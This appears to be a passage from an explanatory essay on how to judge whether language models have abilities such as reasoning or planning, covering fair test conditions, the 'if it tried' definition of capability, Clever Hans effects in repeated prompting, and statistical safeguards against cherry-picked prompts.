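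A model may fail to show an ability because the test makes an unrelated demand, such as answering a question about grammar instead of just using it, or because the model has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers, without writing anything down. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", but after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks".

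A third obstacle is interference within the model. Small networks that learn addition on a clock face (where 9 + 5 gives 2) can develop a general method while still relying partly on answers they memorized earlier. They do badly on new sums until further training removes the memorized answers.

On this account, a model that fails without a chain of thought may have had too little computation, so the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A model may use code if the code removes an obstacle that is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf think counting is such an obstacle in analogies between strings of letters.

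Applying this rule requires a definition of the ability. For example, keeping track of disks is separate from knowing how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but part of carrying out the solution. "Ideal conditions" also need a limit, because nearly any system would succeed if the conditions included the answer.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's method because people use a different one. A network that has learned a general way of adding is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way. A table of memorized sums isn't competent because it can't handle new ones. GPT-4's failures on renamed block problems still count against it, because they are evidence that its method wasn't general, not just that it was unlike a person's.

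Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a good place to start but shouldn't be a requirement. Someone might object that people are the right standard because human thinking is the only undisputed example we have and models learn from human writing. But if the definition of an ability included human biology, no model could have it, and experiments would be pointless. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, similarly question the assumption that researchers should test models on benchmarks meant for people.

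Researchers who compare models with people can set the human standard too high. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. Researchers can either excuse mistakes or count them, as long as they apply the same conditions to models and people.

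### Would the model succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". The quotation marks around "tried" signal that they aren't claiming that models have intentions. Their full definition is roughly this:

A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing it.

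One proposed test checks whether an output is directed at the task. The output should change when a relevant part of the question changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant part does. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt had told it to answer 57 whatever the question was, it would still answer 57 after 23 became 24. The tester discards outputs that fail the test and judges the model on the rest.

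In the Tower of Hanoi tests, the runs in which Claude listed moves without working them out arguably weren't attempts at the task, so they wouldn't count against it. A run in which Claude worked through eight disks and made a mistake would count as a failure under those conditions.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its design and its trained parameters. They treat everything else, including the prompt and any scaffold, as a background condition. This definition clearly allows a chain of thought and a code tool. But they call the boundary largely a convention and suggest treating a very complex scaffold as part of a new model.

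Their definition also partly settles whether a model may use a checker. They imagine a program that produces random text regardless of the question. With a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, it would eventually solve any puzzle whose solution can be written down, but it has no ability to do the task because its output isn't directed at it. GPT-4's plans did depend on the problem. Whether it succeeded "reliably" depends on whether the tester counts each proposal or only the result of the whole loop.

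The table summarizes what the three accounts imply. None of them is mainly about checkers, so the last row extends their general rules.

| Aid | Harding and Sharadin's rule: success when the model tries | Firestone's rule: equal allowances for people | Millière and Rathkopf's rule: no unrelated obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Allowed | Allowed if people get paper | Allowed |
| Code tool | Allowed, unless the scaffold amounts to a new model | Allowed if people get the same tool | Allowed for work outside the ability being tested |
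| Checker | Allowed, but proposals must respond to the problem | Allowed if people get the same reports | Not allowed if judging answers is part of the ability |

### Can a better prompt excuse any failure?

If a model counts as having an ability whenever some conditions bring it out, no failure can prove that it lacks the ability, because an untried prompt might work. Dentella and colleagues raised this objection in the dispute over grammar. The objection is serious because we learn nothing from a claim that no result can count against.

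The best approach is to specify the allowed aids and the token limit before testing. For example, someone might claim that a model can solve a certain kind of puzzle at least half the time, with one of ten listed prompts, at most 64,000 tokens per answer and no tools. If the model solves fewer than half the puzzles whichever listed prompt is used, the claim is false, even if an eleventh prompt works next year, because that result would support a different claim.

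A run of failures can rule out all but low success rates. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 11% for 25 attempts and 1% for 300. So 25 failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate under those conditions is below about 11%.

The tester also has to decide in advance how to choose the best prompt. Suppose a model is only guessing on 50 yes-or-no questions, and the tester tries 20 prompts. The best of the 20 scores will average about 63% by luck. The tester should therefore choose the prompt with one set of questions and report the score on another.

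Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a little extra training is enough to make a model succeed, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The amount of training needed could then measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

Fair conditions can also help show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Firestone describes how researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and had people raise him alongside human children. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the ability for language.

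Firestone also describes an experiment with nine image-recognition networks. They easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Low visual acuity and a restricted choice of labels couldn't explain the networks' failure. Firestone accepts that some other test might still reveal the ability, but few explanations remained other than a lack of it.

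GPT-4 failed on most of the renamed block problems, whichever aid researchers gave it. A later model's success doesn't change that finding about GPT-4.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small movements questioners unknowingly made when the tapping reached the right number. Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner.

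Kambhampati argues that something similar happens when a person keeps prompting a language model until it gets a problem right. The model may only be guessing, while the person, who knows the solution, steers it without meaning to. He asks three questions about any such result:

- Does a person or a program write the follow-up prompts?
- Who certifies that the final answer is correct?
- Do the prompts add knowledge about the problem, or do they only tell the model to try again?

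Even a prompt that seems to contain no information can give the answer away. Suppose a model guesses at yes-or-no questions, and the user asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers. If the model changes its answer each time, its score rises from 50% to 100%, because the user's decision to ask reveals that the answer was wrong. To prevent this, the user can ask "Are you sure?" after every answer and grade only the final one. Another safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the answers do the prompting.

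Other controls each remove one kind of help. Asking the same question again without feedback, as Stechly and colleagues did, shows how much of an improvement comes from extra attempts. Switching off code execution, as Koplow and colleagues did, shows how much depends on running the program. Neither control shows where the method came from, so a reader also needs to see the prompts and what the model sent to the tool. In MAKER's Tower of Hanoi solution, for example, the strategy came from the prompt.

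Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. If an expert steers a model to a good plan, that shows the expert can plan with the model's help. In practice, what a person can do with a model is often the more important question. Someone worried about malware, for example, needs to know whether an inexperienced programmer could create it using a particular model.

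### Evidence and definitions

Some of this disagreement depends on facts researchers can establish. Supporters of the strict view should give a model more credit if it writes working programs for newly invented puzzles, or if it solves unfamiliar problems without tools or feedback. Later models provided this kind of evidence against the Arizona State group's view that language models only retrieve plans. Supporters of the broad view should give a model less credit if its programs stop working when a rule changes, or if a random guesser does nearly as well with the same checker.

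No experiment can settle whether "reasoning" includes carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake, whether "planning" includes knowing that the plan is correct, or whether "the model" includes the software around it. These are choices of definition, but they should be consistent. A definition that lets people use paper should also let a model write out its steps, unless there is a good reason for the difference. People also shouldn't change their definition after seeing the results.

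The best definition of an ability depends on what someone wants to know. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has memorized which vases are which. An auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has seen can safely employ him, but one who sells unfamiliar vases needs someone who can recognize a forgery.
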